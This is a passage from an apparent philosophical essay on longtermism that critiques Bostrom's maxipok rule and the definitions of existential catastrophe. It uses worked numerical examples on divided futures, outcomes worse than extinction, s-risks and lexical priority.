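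If they are right about fussiness, what the rule covers depends on the benchmark for measuring losses. On MacAskill's illustrative figures, we have an 80% chance of surviving, and the future if we survive is worth 10% of the best feasible one. Making survival certain would add 2% of the best feasible value, while making the future as good as possible if we survive would add 72%. He treats these as separate goals, and uses "existential catastrophe" for near-total losses of value. A defender who measures losses against the best feasible future could count much of the second goal as preventing existential catastrophe. The rule would then cover what MacAskill wants people to work on, but only up to the threshold. If the threshold is 10%, the rule gives no reason to turn a future worth 11% of the best feasible one into the best one.

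### Uncertainty about what is valuable

This might seem to confirm that the broad definition presupposes a theory of value. One participant in the discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report complained that the definition makes everything depend on what "value" means. He suggested that, for Christians, proof that their religion was a hoax would count as an existential catastrophe. Another thought the definition assumed something close to utilitarianism. The reply was that it isn't tied to any one moral framework.

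Bostrom goes further and treats uncertainty about value as a reason to avoid existential catastrophe. We may not yet be able to recognise the best futures, so we should preserve our ability to learn what is valuable and act on it. An existential catastrophe would take that ability away.

Suppose a genie will permanently create whichever of two futures we name. We think each is equally likely to be the better one, and that the better one is worth 1 and the other 0.1. If we name one now, the expected value is 0.55. We could instead ask the genie to wait while we investigate, with a 5% risk that we go extinct in the meantime. If we would then choose correctly 90% of the time, waiting is worth 0.95 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1), or about 0.86. Waiting is better as long as we would then have more than about a 53% chance of choosing correctly. With a threshold of 0.5, maxipok also favours waiting, which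 gives us an 85.5% chance of reaching the threshold, compared with 50% if we choose now.

This is a good reply for today's decisions. It also suggests that Common-sense Utopia isn't a catastrophe as long as its people can still change course. MacAskill uses the term "viatopia" for a society that can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A free, peaceful and curious utopia might well be one. The damage would come later, if people made their arrangements permanent without noticing what they were missing.

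Still, keeping options open is valuable only if people eventually use them well, and MacAskill and Assadi warn that future people may learn what is good and not care. Keeping options open isn't morally neutral either, because on some environmentalist views spreading to other stars would itself be a moral catastrophe, and keeping that option open risks it. And once a permanent choice has to be made, someone must judge which futures are good enough.

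Uncertainty about which theory is true makes the gamble with the utopia much less of a problem for maxipok. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, we think three theories are equally likely. Two are bounded and value Common-sense Utopia at 0.8, while the third is linear and values it at 0.0001. If the threshold for an okay outcome is 10%, the utopia has a two in three chance of being okay, and the gamble has at most a 0.1% chance. Maxipok would favour the gamble only for someone more than 99.9% sure that the utopia falls below the threshold.

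Expected value is harder to apply here because we need to compare the stakes across theories. If the best future is better than extinction by the same amount on all three theories, the utopia is worth about 0.53 on average, far more than the gamble. But if that difference is more than about 1,800 times larger on the linear theory than on the other two, the gamble has the higher expected value. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the assumption of equal stakes because, they say, someone who learned that the universe was a billion times larger than they had thought would then have to give the linear theory less than a billionth of its former weight. They find it more plausible that more is at stake on the linear theory.

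MacAskill and Assadi see a danger in letting the stakes vary like this. One theory might hold that the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than ordinary ones, another that they are a hundred thousand times better, and a third that they are ten billion times better. If our confidence in these theories falls more slowly than the stakes rise, the most extreme theories always dominate, and the expected value of the best use of resources may not be finite.

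Maxipok avoids this problem, since we only need to know whether a future counts as okay on each theory. But ignoring the stakes can also produce a terrible answer. Suppose we have 51% credence in one theory and 49% in another. The first future is worth 0.11 on the first theory and nothing on the second. The second future is worth 0.09 on the first theory and 1 on the second. If the threshold for an okay future is 0.1, maxipok favours the first future by 51% to 49%, although if the two theories have equal stakes, the second has more than nine times the expected value.

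## A future divided among groups with different values

People who disagree about what is valuable may never have to settle the question, because space is big enough for each group to take a part and live there as it likes. If some groups use their part as well as possible and the others waste theirs, the value of the future is roughly the share of space that the first groups hold, which could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

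Such a division could last. MacAskill and Assadi think it plausible that a group controlling a star system could hold it against a much stronger attacker. The attacker would have to cross enormous distances and would struggle to aim at anything light years away, while the defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. The first settlement of space might then determine who owns what for as long as civilisation exists.

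Maxipok gives poor guidance in this future. With the threshold at 0.1, a follower of the rule would be indifferent between good groups holding 15% of space and holding 95%. Raising the threshold to 0.5 wouldn't solve the problem, because the follower would then treat 51% and 95% alike. The rule would avoid this problem if Dichotomy were true, since Dichotomy implies that these in-between futures won't happen.

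Dichotomy is a claim about the world rather than a definition, so it could be false. If it is true, maxipok gives the same answers as expected value. Knowing this would let people consider only the chance of catastrophe, without estimating how good each surviving civilisation would be.

### Beckstead's objection and Bostrom's reply

The argument goes back to 2013, when the philosopher Nick Beckstead pointed out a gap in Bostrom's case for putting existential risk first. Bostrom had argued that the future could be so vast that our effect on it matters more than anything else, and that we can reduce existential risk by more than a ridiculously small amount. Beckstead granted both points, but noted that they don't rule out a better way to affect the future than reducing existential risk.

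The alternatives Beckstead had in mind were trajectory changes, meaning lasting changes in how the world develops. His example of something that mostly just sped things up was Edison's light bulb, which someone else would have invented later if Edison hadn't. He contrasted it with the US Constitution. A different group of men could easily have written a different one, and the framers' choices still matter because the Constitution is hard to amend. Beckstead agreed that preventing extinction would be better than making the future a millionth better. But he added that the bigger problem isn't always the better one to work on, since it may be harder to solve or already have plenty of people working on it.

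He proposed that longtermists aim to improve the world's trajectory in general, and counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme case of this. The term "trajectory change" has since narrowed. *Past and future trajectory changes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses it only for improvements that come from something other than preventing existential catastrophe.

In a reply that Beckstead published with his post, Bostrom first complained that we can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until we reach something like "do what is best". A philosopher who stops there, he wrote, has achieved "perfect sterility". The warning is fair, but it also applies to Bostrom's defenders. Beckstead widened the aim of the rule, while they widen the meaning of "existential catastrophe", and either change turns the rule into "do what is best" if taken far enough.

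Bostrom then made the reply by definition himself, writing that many trajectory changes are already existential catastrophes because getting permanently stuck in a radically suboptimal state is one. But in a passage that *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes, he also said that the concept of existential risk is more useful if likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If futures vary continuously, he told Beckstead, we need a more complicated calculation, and he suggested that global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously. So Bostrom himself thought that the usefulness of the broad definition depends on how sharply likely futures divide.

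### Dichotomy made precise

MacAskill and Assadi state Dichotomy in terms of the difference human-originating life makes to the value of the universe. Nearly all the probability has to lie in two clusters, one near zero and one at some high value. This also has to be true whatever we do, so no action can move a future outside the clusters.

The second requirement is easy to overlook. Suppose every surviving civilisation is heading for an even split of space between good and wasteful groups. Possible futures then form two clusters, at 0 and 0.5. If negotiators could change the split to 60:40 in favour of the good groups, they would raise the upper cluster, but a follower of maxipok would have no reason to try.

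They also restate maxipok, which is an instruction, as a claim that can be true or false. The claim is that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best in its existential impact. They compare each action with a baseline in which we waste the time or money we control. For example, "near-best" could mean 90% of the greatest possible impact and "close to near-best" could mean 88%.

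Those figures leave very little room for trajectory impact. Let *M* be the most that any available action could add by making catastrophe less likely, and *T* the most that any could add by improving the future in other ways. As long as the action that adds *M* does no harm in other ways, the best action overall adds at least *M*, and a near-best action adds at least 0.9*M*. At most *T* of this is trajectory impact, so the near-best action's existential impact is at least 0.9*M* − *T*. This is sure to be at least 0.88*M* if *T* is no more than 0.02*M*. The precise version is therefore safe if the most we could add by improving surviving civilisations is no more than a fiftieth of the most we could add by preventing catastrophes.

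As an invented example, suppose that civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving and that good groups will hold half of its resources if it does. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. In MacAskill and Assadi's formula, an action's existential impact is (*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b and its trajectory impact is *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b), where *P* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, *K* is the average value of the future if we do, and the subscripts *x* and *b* mean with and without the action. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points adds (0.82 − 0.80) × 0.5 = 0.01, which is all existential impact. Raising good groups' share of resources by five percentage points adds 0.80 × (0.55 − 0.50) = 0.04, which is all trajectory impact.

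If these are the best actions of each kind, *T* is four times *M*. *T* would be as low as a fiftieth of *M* only if nobody could raise the well-used share by more than 0.025 percentage points.

The example assumes that people could raise the share by five points, which may be much harder than cutting the risk by two. The gains would be equal if they could raise it by only 1.25 points. But we can't settle what people can achieve by defining "existential catastrophe" differently.

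### What a wider definition changes

A defender might say that the example counts too few futures as catastrophes. The average share could be one half even if nobody uses space well in some surviving civilisations, and the broad definition counts those futures as catastrophes too.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction, a 30% chance that civilisation survives but wastes everything, and a 50% chance of a divided future in which good groups hold 80% of resources. Civilisation still has an 80% chance of surviving, and if it does, the average share of resources used well is still one half. This table compares three possible actions.

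| Action | Total gain | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the risk of extinction by two points | 0.01 | Existential impact | Existential impact |
| Turn five points of the chance of total waste into a chance of the divided future | 0.04 | Trajectory impact | Existential impact |
| Raise the good groups' share of the divided future from 80% to 88% | 0.04 | Trajectory impact | Trajectory impact |

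The definition matters in the middle row. Under the narrow definition, the chance of avoiding catastrophe stays at 80% while the average value after survival rises from 0.50 to 0.55, so the action has a trajectory impact of 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. Under the broad definition, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 50% to 55% while the value of a future without catastrophe stays at 0.80, so the action has an existential impact of 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. Widening the definition moves the whole gain from trajectory impact to existential impact without changing the total.

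The broad definition therefore improves the rule's advice. A follower of maxipok would cut the risk of extinction and gain 0.01 under the narrow definition, but would make total waste less likely and gain 0.04 under the broad one. They would still see no point in the last action, which would also gain 0.04. If nobody could change how a divided future turned out, the precise version of maxipok would be true in this example under the broad definition and false under the narrow one.

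If catastrophes leave some value, averaging *L*, the expected value of the future is *PK* + (1 − *P*)*L*, and we also have to count changes in *L*. This total still doesn't depend on which futures we classify as catastrophes.

MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, divide expected value in nearly the same way, approximating it as the product of two factors. "Surviving" is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* explains that not surviving is broader than it sounds, because it includes anything that locks in a future of almost no value.

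If Surviving (*S*) and Flourishing (*F*) are multiplied together, raising *F* to 100% would add *S*(1 − *F*) to the product, and raising *S* to 100% would add *F*(1 − *S*). On MacAskill's illustrative figures of 80% for *S* and 10% for *F*, the first gain is 36 times the second. With 99% for *S* and 1% for *F*, it is almost 10,000 times as large.

These ratios depend heavily on the definition. In the example with the wasteful civilisations, the narrow definition gives an *S* of 0.8 and an *F* of 0.5, so imperfect Flourishing is four times as big a problem as imperfect Surviving. The broad definition gives an *S* of 0.5 and an *F* of 0.8, which reverses the ratio. The product is 0.40 both times because only the definition has changed. Anyone who asks whether survival or quality has more room for improvement should first say whether a surviving but worthless civilisation counts as a failure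 of survival or of quality.

Even with a precise comparison of the two problems, we wouldn't know which to work on. MacAskill considers tractability (how much progress extra work would bring) the strongest argument against his own view, and he claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. He also thinks a world that needs saving from extinction is likely to be worse coordinated than average and so to have a worse future. If such worlds would use only 30% of their resources well, cutting the risk of extinction by two percentage points would add 0.006 instead of 0.01.

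### Would civilisations converge on the good?

Bostrom suggested that the facts might favour him because extinction is all or nothing, and perhaps many good enough civilisations would over time "asymptote to the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that any civilisation able to achieve, say, 1% of possible value would go on to achieve, say, 90%. They compare it to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough, while others escape.

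Convergence would support Dichotomy even if civilisations converged on something mediocre. If cultural evolution pushed every survivor towards the same society, and nobody could prevent it, the future's value would depend only on whether civilisation survived. But an immortal dictator with no rivals wouldn't face evolutionary pressure and could do almost anything. Such a dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. MacAskill and Assadi also expect future people to understand evolutionary pressures well enough to coordinate against them.

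Wealth provides a better argument for convergence. People quickly run out of useful things to buy for themselves, but there is always more good to do. Suppose someone gets 100 × ln *x* units of satisfaction from spending £*x* on herself and 0.001 units from each pound she spends on doing good. She spends her first £100,000 on herself, because each of those pounds gives her more than 0.001 units. She spends the rest on doing good. If she has £1 billion, that is 99.99% of her money, even though her moral motives are very weak.

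So if people in the far future are rich enough, almost everyone might spend almost everything on what they think is good. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires don't fade with wealth either. Someone might want to live for as long as possible, or to collect galaxies as a hobby. A person's desire to be the richest fades once they are, but if many people have this desire, they will never collectively run out of uses for money. People with strong moral motives may also be wrong about what is good, and build endless temples to their god.

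A commenter on *Against Maxipok* offers a partial defence. Some people want to do whatever is right, whatever that turns out to be, and others want something specific, such as helping chickens. If people of the first kind share their evidence, theorems about rational agreement suggest that they will reach similar views on which moral theories are likely to be true, and so aim at similar futures. Those theorems generally assume that everyone starts from the same prior probabilities, which is a strong assumption in ethics. As the commenter accepts, sharing information also won't reconcile the aims of someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows. If both kinds of people settle space, the future will still be divided.

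In the discussion of Beckstead's post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a different reason to expect sharp thresholds. He saw the future as close to a pass–fail test, in which people either build a stable, self-improving AI that works out what is good and pursues it, or lose the chance forever. Beckstead agreed that such thresholds were possible, but said that smaller changes might matter more in a decentralised world of markets or democracies. Yudkowsky's view is plausible if one system ends up controlling everything, but if several systems share control, some may pass the test and others fail.

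### Why all-or-nothing values don't make an all-or-nothing future

The extremity of the best is the hypothesis that the most efficient use of resources is vastly better than nearly all the others. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this doesn't guarantee Dichotomy if different groups control different resources. Suppose that the most efficient use is to produce valorium, which is a thousand times as good as anything else people produce, and that groups who want it hold 30% of space. If a future with valorium everywhere is worth 1 and a future with none is worth 0.001, this one is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.001, or just over 0.30. Each star system has either the highest possible value or almost none, so the future's total value depends on how many are of each kind.

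The same is true within a group, or even within one person's budget, since people can spend part of their resources on the best things and the rest on themselves. Another commenter on *Against Maxipok*, who is sympathetic to the hypothesis, says that a future without thorough moral reflection would probably have little value. But the commenter thinks that, if this reflection happens, much depends on the percentage of resources people use as it recommends, which could be any percentage.

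Trade might support Dichotomy more strongly. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether a great future needs only some people with the right values, if they can bargain with everyone else. Suppose one group wants to fill the universe with valuable lives and cares equally about every galaxy, while its neighbour cares only about owning the nearest stars. If each starts with half of space, the first group could trade its nearby stars for almost all the distant galaxies, going from 50% of resources to nearly 100%. Trades like this would move divided futures towards the upper cluster, but they wouldn't help if both groups wanted distant galaxies.

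Of the supports for the rule, bounded value is weakened least when the future is divided among groups with different values. In one theory from the last section, each utopia closes half the remaining gap to the limit on value. On that theory, good groups could hold only one in a billion of the 10²² star systems within reach and still fall short of the limit by a negligible amount.

However, MacAskill and Assadi note that the limit has to fall within quite a narrow range. It must be low enough that most surviving civilisations come near it, but high enough that the world isn't near it already, or there would be little to gain from a long future. The argument also assumes that the other groups merely waste their resources, and it fails if they use them in ways that cause great suffering.

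### Lock-ins that leave less than a tenth

Cotton-Barratt thinks that MacAskill and Assadi argue against a version of maxipok that is too easy to refute. He says this very strong version needs a very strong version of Dichotomy to support it, which he finds implausible to begin with. He doubts that Bostrom would have accepted that version of Dichotomy when he wrote about maxipok. Cotton-Barratt's own, weaker version is that most harmful lock-ins would leave the world less than 10% as good. He accepts that an even split of the universe between a good civilisation and a bad one would be an exception, but he thinks the claim could still guide a lot of what we do.

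Whether the rule survives its exceptions depends on how much value is at stake in them, as well as how many there are. Suppose there are ten possible lock-ins. Nine are existential catastrophes that would destroy all future value, and together they have a 9% chance of happening, which we could cut to 8.1%. If the future is otherwise worth 0.5, on a scale where using all of space well is worth 1, this adds 0.0045 in expected value. The tenth is a division of space that isn't an existential catastrophe. It has a 90% chance of happening, and if it does, we could raise the share of space used well by five percentage points. This adds 0.045, ten times as much as reducing the risk of the other nine.

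These figures are invented too, and others would support Cotton-Barratt. If the division had only a 5% chance of happening, the same work on it would add just 0.0025. So his claim would support maxipok better if it were about the lock-ins that people are likely to face and can influence, rather than most lock-ins. Nobody has yet listed those lock-ins and estimated how much value each would leave.

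### Division among very many groups

The commenter who defended convergence also argues that division could support the rule. If there were a vast number of groups, the good and bad ones would average out, and most futures would have about the same total value. The average would then be hard to influence, so the priority would be to avoid extinction before the division happened. The commenter accepts that MacAskill and Assadi's objection is stronger if there are only a few groups.

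Statistics partly support the commenter. Suppose each of *N* equal groups has a 50% chance of using its share well, independently of the others. The standard deviation of the well-used share, a measure of how far it typically falls from its average, is √(0.25/*N*). With four groups it is 25 percentage points, but with 10,000 it is only half a point. With that many groups, possible futures would lie close to 0 or 0.5, as the first half of Dichotomy requires.

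But the groups may not be independent. They might all inherit ideas from the same society, copy the same AI systems or settle space under the same treaty. If the correlation between any two groups is ρ, the standard deviation becomes √(0.25 × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*)).

| Number of groups | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if the correlation is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 points | 29 points |
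| 100 | 5 points | 17 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 16 points |

Even with this small correlation, the spread never falls below about 16 points, however many groups there are. A few large territories would also keep the spread from shrinking much. If one group controlled half of space, it wouldn't matter much how many others shared the rest. MacAskill and Assadi expect territory to depend roughly on how powerful each group is when settlement begins, so very unequal shares are quite likely.

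Even if everything did average out, people might still be able to change the average. Improving one of 10,000 independent groups would hardly change it. But something that raised every group's chance of using its share well from 50% to 55%, such as better public debate before anyone left the solar system, would move the whole upper cluster from 0.50 to 0.55. Averaging removes luck from the total, but not influences that all the groups share. The commenter's argument works only if nothing we do before the division affects many groups at once.

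### What to do when unsure

Nobody knows whether civilisations converge, whether value has a limit or how many groups will settle space. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this uncertainty counts against Dichotomy. If we average a distribution that has two sharp clusters with a distribution that is spread out, the result isn't dichotomous.

That is true, but it isn't enough to decide what to do. Suppose we are unsure whether the future will be divided, as in the original example, or dichotomous, in which case every surviving civilisation achieves the benchmark whatever we do. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by two points adds 0.01 in a divided future and 0.02 in a dichotomous one. Work to raise the well-used share by five points adds 0.04 in a divided future and nothing in a dichotomous one.

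| Chance that the future is divided | Expected gain from cutting risk | Expected gain from raising the share |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| 40% | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 60% | 0.014 | 0.024 |

Someone who thinks a divided future is only 20% likely has a non-dichotomous view of the future overall, but should still cut the risk. Someone who thinks it is 60% likely should work on the share instead. Whether maxipok is the right guide for someone therefore depends on how likely they think Dichotomy is and how much they could achieve.

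Whether cutting the risk is better also depends on the stakes. If the best future is ten times as valuable when Dichotomy is true as when it is false, cutting the risk is better unless the chance of a divided future is above about 87%. MacAskill and Assadi consider one argument for expecting such a difference. On this argument, civilisations would discover any objective moral truths and converge on the good, so a failure to converge would mean that there are no such truths, and much less is at stake without them. They reply that there could be objective truths without convergence, because people can know the truth and ignore it. The commenter adds that many philosophers who reject objective moral truths still think it matters just as much whether we help the poor.

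For bounded value, MacAskill and Assadi consider five ways to put different theories on one scale, such as making the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes equal on every theory. Under all five, the best outcomes are no better if value has a reasonably low limit than if it doesn't. Two of the five raise the stakes if the extremity of the best is true, but they also let ever more extreme theories dominate, as the last section described.

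### Whether smaller changes can last

All of this assumes that raising the well-used share would make a permanent difference. One reader of Beckstead's post doubted this, arguing that our descendants will be much cleverer than we are, so they can fix any problem we leave them except extinction, and that anything they can't fix will count as an existential catastrophe anyway.

Beckstead later conceded that people would probably detect and repair most flaws, provided that they had the right values and were roughly on the right track. But he pointed out that a flaw can be permanent without being drastic. If an early market allots the resources of space according to wealth, and the people who would use them well happen to be poorer, the future will be somewhat worse forever. A constitution that favours some groups might require such a large majority to amend that it is never reformed. He also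 mentioned technical standards that aren't worth the cost of replacing, but thought that keeping them would lose only an extremely small fraction of the future's value.

A division of space defended by AI systems could be much harder to undo than a constitution. But the commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubts that even an AI with fixed goals would stay the same, because it would keep learning, and new experiences can change what its concepts mean. An AI that enforced a treaty about the rights of "persons" might come to apply the word to beings that the treaty's drafters never imagined. If such drift eventually erased the effects of our choices, raising the well-used share would be worth very little. But with the figures used here, a five-point rise in that share that lasts is worth four times as much as a two-point cut in risk, so it is the better choice if it has more than a one in four chance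 of lasting.

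## A future worse than extinction

Nearly all the futures we have valued so far have been worth between 0 and 1, and on that scale extinction is the worst outcome. But a future in which everyone is in agony for as long as civilisation lasts would be worse than extinction, so its value is negative.

*Beyond Existential Risk* calls one such future Common-sense Infernotopia. All the resources of the solar system go towards supporting a huge number of beings, who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. MacAskill and Assadi imagine that we are heading for this future and could use a powerful technology to try to avoid it. The technology would either bring civilisation to a painless end before the suffering began or produce an Infernotopia with ten times as many victims. They find it fairly plausible that ten times as many victims would be ten times as bad. If so, we should use the technology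 only if the chance of the larger Infernotopia is below 10%. (The paper applies the 10% limit to the chance of the painless end, which must be a slip.)

Maxipok gives no guidance here. Infernotopia and premature extinction are both existential catastrophes under the broad definition, so the chance of an okay outcome is zero whatever we do. A follower of the rule would be indifferent between using the technology and letting Infernotopia happen, even if the technology were certain to bring painless extinction.

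The rule does more harm when an okay outcome is possible. In an invented example, option A has a 10% risk of painless extinction and option B has a 9% risk of a future worth −10. If the catastrophe is avoided, either option leads to the benchmark, which is worth 1.

| Option | Chance of an okay outcome | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A: 10% risk of extinction | 90% | 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90 |
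| B: 9% risk of a future worth −10 | 91% | 0.91 × 1 + 0.09 × (−10) = 0.01 |

Maxipok ranks B above A because B is slightly less likely to end in catastrophe, although A has ninety times the expected value. A is better whenever the bad future is worth less than about −0.11, so this ranking would be a mistake even if that future were much less bad than −10. If it is worth −10, B is better only if the risk of that future is below about 0.9%.

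With a fixed threshold and no negative values, we could never lose more than the whole value of the benchmark by following maxipok. That limit no longer holds once a future can be worse than extinction. If the bad future were worth −20, B's expected value would fall to −0.89. MacAskill and Assadi argue that we could make any Infernotopia twice as bad by making it much bigger.

Moving the threshold can correct the choice between A and B, but only if it is set below zero, which would make extinction count as an okay outcome. At any threshold between 0 and 1, B is ahead by one percentage point, whereas at any threshold between −10 and 0, A is certain to pass and B has only a 91% chance.

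### When one catastrophe prevents another

Bostrom noticed that some outcomes could be worse than extinction. In his 2013 paper, he sorts risks by scope and severity, and counts a risk as existential only if its severity is at least "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. He adds in a footnote that one could extend the scale to "hellish" severity, for conditions much worse than death, but he doesn't explore this possibility.

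He also concedes that every premature extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, even if it is relatively benign on some theories of value. And he accepts that an existential catastrophe can be beneficial, for instance if it prevents a worse one that "would otherwise certainly have occurred".

These concessions make the definition consistent, but they don't help anyone following the rule. If the worse catastrophe is certain, maxipok ranks it equal to the milder one. If it is slightly less than certain, maxipok ranks risking it above accepting the milder one. Suppose a regime has a 95% chance of creating a future worth −10 and a 5% chance of falling, after which people would achieve the benchmark. Letting it continue has an expected value of about −9.5, compared with 0 for painless extinction. Maxipok still ranks letting it continue above extinction, because a 5% chance of an okay outcome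 is better than none.

Many people would agree, because they think it would be wrong to kill everyone whatever the expected value. Bostrom suggests that if genocide is wrong, killing all of humanity probably is too. But this is an objection to killing, and maxipok would also require us to deflect an asteroid that was about to cause the extinction painlessly, even if the regime had only a one in a billion chance of falling.

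### Extinction as the benchmark

Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as an event that is about as bad as premature extinction or worse. She notes that this definition picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is very bad, which some people deny. On some views in population ethics, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for particular people, so it is unclear how bad it would be if future people never existed. Other views give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Some people think humans harm other species so much that our early extinction would be good overall.

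People who hold these views might still consider a permanent totalitarian takeover a catastrophe. Greaves says they would need a different benchmark, which would depend on why they don't think extinction is very bad. For someone concerned about our effects on animals, she suggests measuring catastrophes against the intrinsic value of the human lives that extinction would prevent.

Suppose α in her formula is 50%, so that an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys more than half of the expected value that extinction would. If the world has chosen option B, the expected value of the future is 0.01, so any event that reduced it by more than 0.005 would count as an existential catastrophe.

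The results are absurd if the future's expected value is negative. Suppose it is −1, and a reform would raise it to −0.6. Extinction would "destroy" −1, so an event counts as an existential catastrophe if it causes a loss greater than half of that, or −0.5. The reform causes a loss of −0.4, so it counts as an existential catastrophe even though it makes the future better. We could avoid this by measuring losses against a fixed amount, such as the gap between extinction and the benchmark, but extinction would then be a catastrophe only when the future was expected to be good enough.

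On some theories of value, survival could easily have negative expected value. If value has a low upper limit, a utopia around a single star might already be close to it, while suffering could still get worse as it spread to all 10²² star systems within reach. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that on such a theory, survival has negative expected value if the chance of the worst future is more than about one in 10²². Promoting extinction might then be one of the best things to do, a conclusion that would never follow from maxipok. This conclusion is at least as good a reason to doubt the theory as to doubt maxipok. If surviving futures are instead worth either 1 or −10, survival has negative expected value only if more than one in eleven of them is the bad kind.

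The requirement that a catastrophe be permanent causes a different problem. In a case Greaves calls Short-lived Astronomical Suffering, a powerful sadist creates more people this century than we would expect to live after 2200, and tortures them throughout their lives. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. This could reduce expected value as much as extinction would, but it doesn't count as an existential catastrophe because the loss isn't permanent.

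Excluding such cases is reasonable for a definition people use to choose research topics, but risky for one they use to make decisions. Suppose the torture is worth −2 and the future after 2200 is worth 1. The total is −1, which is worse than extinction, yet the outcome is okay if only permanent losses count. Under maxipok, we should accept it to remove even the smallest risk of extinction.

### Where suffering risks belong

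A separate class for the worst outcomes might solve these problems. The Foundational Research Institute focused on preventing such outcomes. Its 2017 talk *S-risks* defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. According to the Alignment Forum's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, these risks fall under Bostrom's original definition of existential risk. But 80,000 Hours says that people who work on existential risk don't put special emphasis on preventing extreme suffering, and that research on s-risks is meant to fill this gap.

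Some s-risks do not fit neatly into the broad definition. The Foundational Research Institute imagines a universe that is a quarter full of suffering and three-quarters full of happiness. If suffering and happiness matter equally, and a universe full of happiness is worth 1, this one is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. With a threshold of 0.1, it counts as a success under maxipok. If suffering matters three times as much as happiness, this universe is no better than extinction, and if suffering matters ten times as much, it is worth −1.75.

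LessWrong describes a universe filled with slightly unhappy experiences as an s-risk but probably not a fate worse than death. A class based on the amount of suffering will therefore include some futures better than extinction. The Foundational Research Institute's definition would exclude this example because the suffering isn't severe.

Other definitions come closer to what the rule needs. The EA Forum's *Hellish existential catastrophe* describes a catastrophe that destroys humanity's potential and creates negative value on an astronomical scale. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) proposes that the design of any advanced AI should be very different from any design that could have effects worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. An engineer could follow this advice without calculating the expected value of the future, but would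 still have to decide how much extra risk of extinction to accept in order to keep the designs different.

### Ranking catastrophes and weighting them

The smallest change to maxipok would be another tie-breaker, favouring the less severe catastrophe. Maxipok would then rank a painless end above Infernotopia when those are the only possibilities, but the choice between A and B wouldn't change, because their chances of an okay outcome differ.

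Under a strict ranking, we would first make a hellish future as unlikely as possible, and consider extinction only to break ties. We would therefore choose A, which carries no risk of a hellish future. But we would also choose certain, painless extinction over an option with a one in a billion chance of a hellish future and the benchmark otherwise. Since extinction is the surest way to prevent future suffering, we would nearly always have to favour it.

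Philosophers call this kind of ranking lexical priority, because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that such theories are in danger of becoming irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical when outcomes are uncertain. All three problems arise here. If the priority applied only when a hellish future was certain, it would almost never matter. If it applied to any chance of one, we would have to choose extinction. And if it applied only above a probability of one in a million, two projects that each added a risk of 0.6 in a million would be permissible separately but not together.

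*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) defends lexical priority against this criticism by arguing that it can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. Even if that is right in general, a defender of maxipok would still have to explain why a tiny chance of a hellish future should outweigh near-certain extinction. The Foundational Research Institute doesn't claim this. In its talk, it rejects the argument that we should prevent s-risks first because they are the worst risks. It says we also need to know how likely they are, how much we can do about them and how many people are already working on them.

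Weighting catastrophes is more promising. Suppose each catastrophe carries a penalty equal to how far its value falls below the benchmark, so the penalty is 1 for extinction and 11 for a future worth −10. We choose the option with the lowest expected penalty. The expected penalty is 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 for A and 0.09 × 11 = 0.99 for B. Subtracting these from 1 gives 0.90 and 0.01, the expected values in the table.

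The weighted rule matches expected value here because every okay outcome is worth 1. The two can disagree when okay outcomes differ in value. For example, the weighted rule would still favour the world government that reduces future value by 5%, because it doesn't penalise a future worth 0.95. Weighting therefore corrects the errors that come from treating all catastrophes alike, but not those that come from using a fixed threshold.

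We often wouldn't need exact weights. Any penalty above about 1.1 for the hellish future makes A the better choice, so we don't have to know whether that future is worth −10 or −1,000. But a single penalty for all hellish futures would treat Infernotopia the same as the version with ten times as many victims. If we instead match the penalty to how bad each future is, we have to value every catastrophe as we would in calculating expected value. It would then be hard to justify ignoring differences between okay futures, which are usually easier to estimate.

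Extinctions also differ from one another. In *Not all extinctions are equal*, Akova (2026) compares them by how much people suffer, whether they consent, whether anyone planned the extinction, whether the decision was legitimate and whether it is reversible. He argues that preventing the worse ones should take priority. For a longtermist who expects a good future, these differences add little to how bad an extinction would be. Bostrom estimates that at least 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth, more than a million times as many as are alive today, so even a very painful extinction would be bad mainly because of the lives it prevented.

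The differences matter much more if the future is bad. In one of Akova's scenarios, ecological collapse has left a small population with grim prospects, and everyone voluntarily joins a painless death programme. He suggests it might be wrong to stop them. Under maxipok, we should stop them if there is any chance of recovery, because their deaths would be a premature extinction.

### Could the victims leave?

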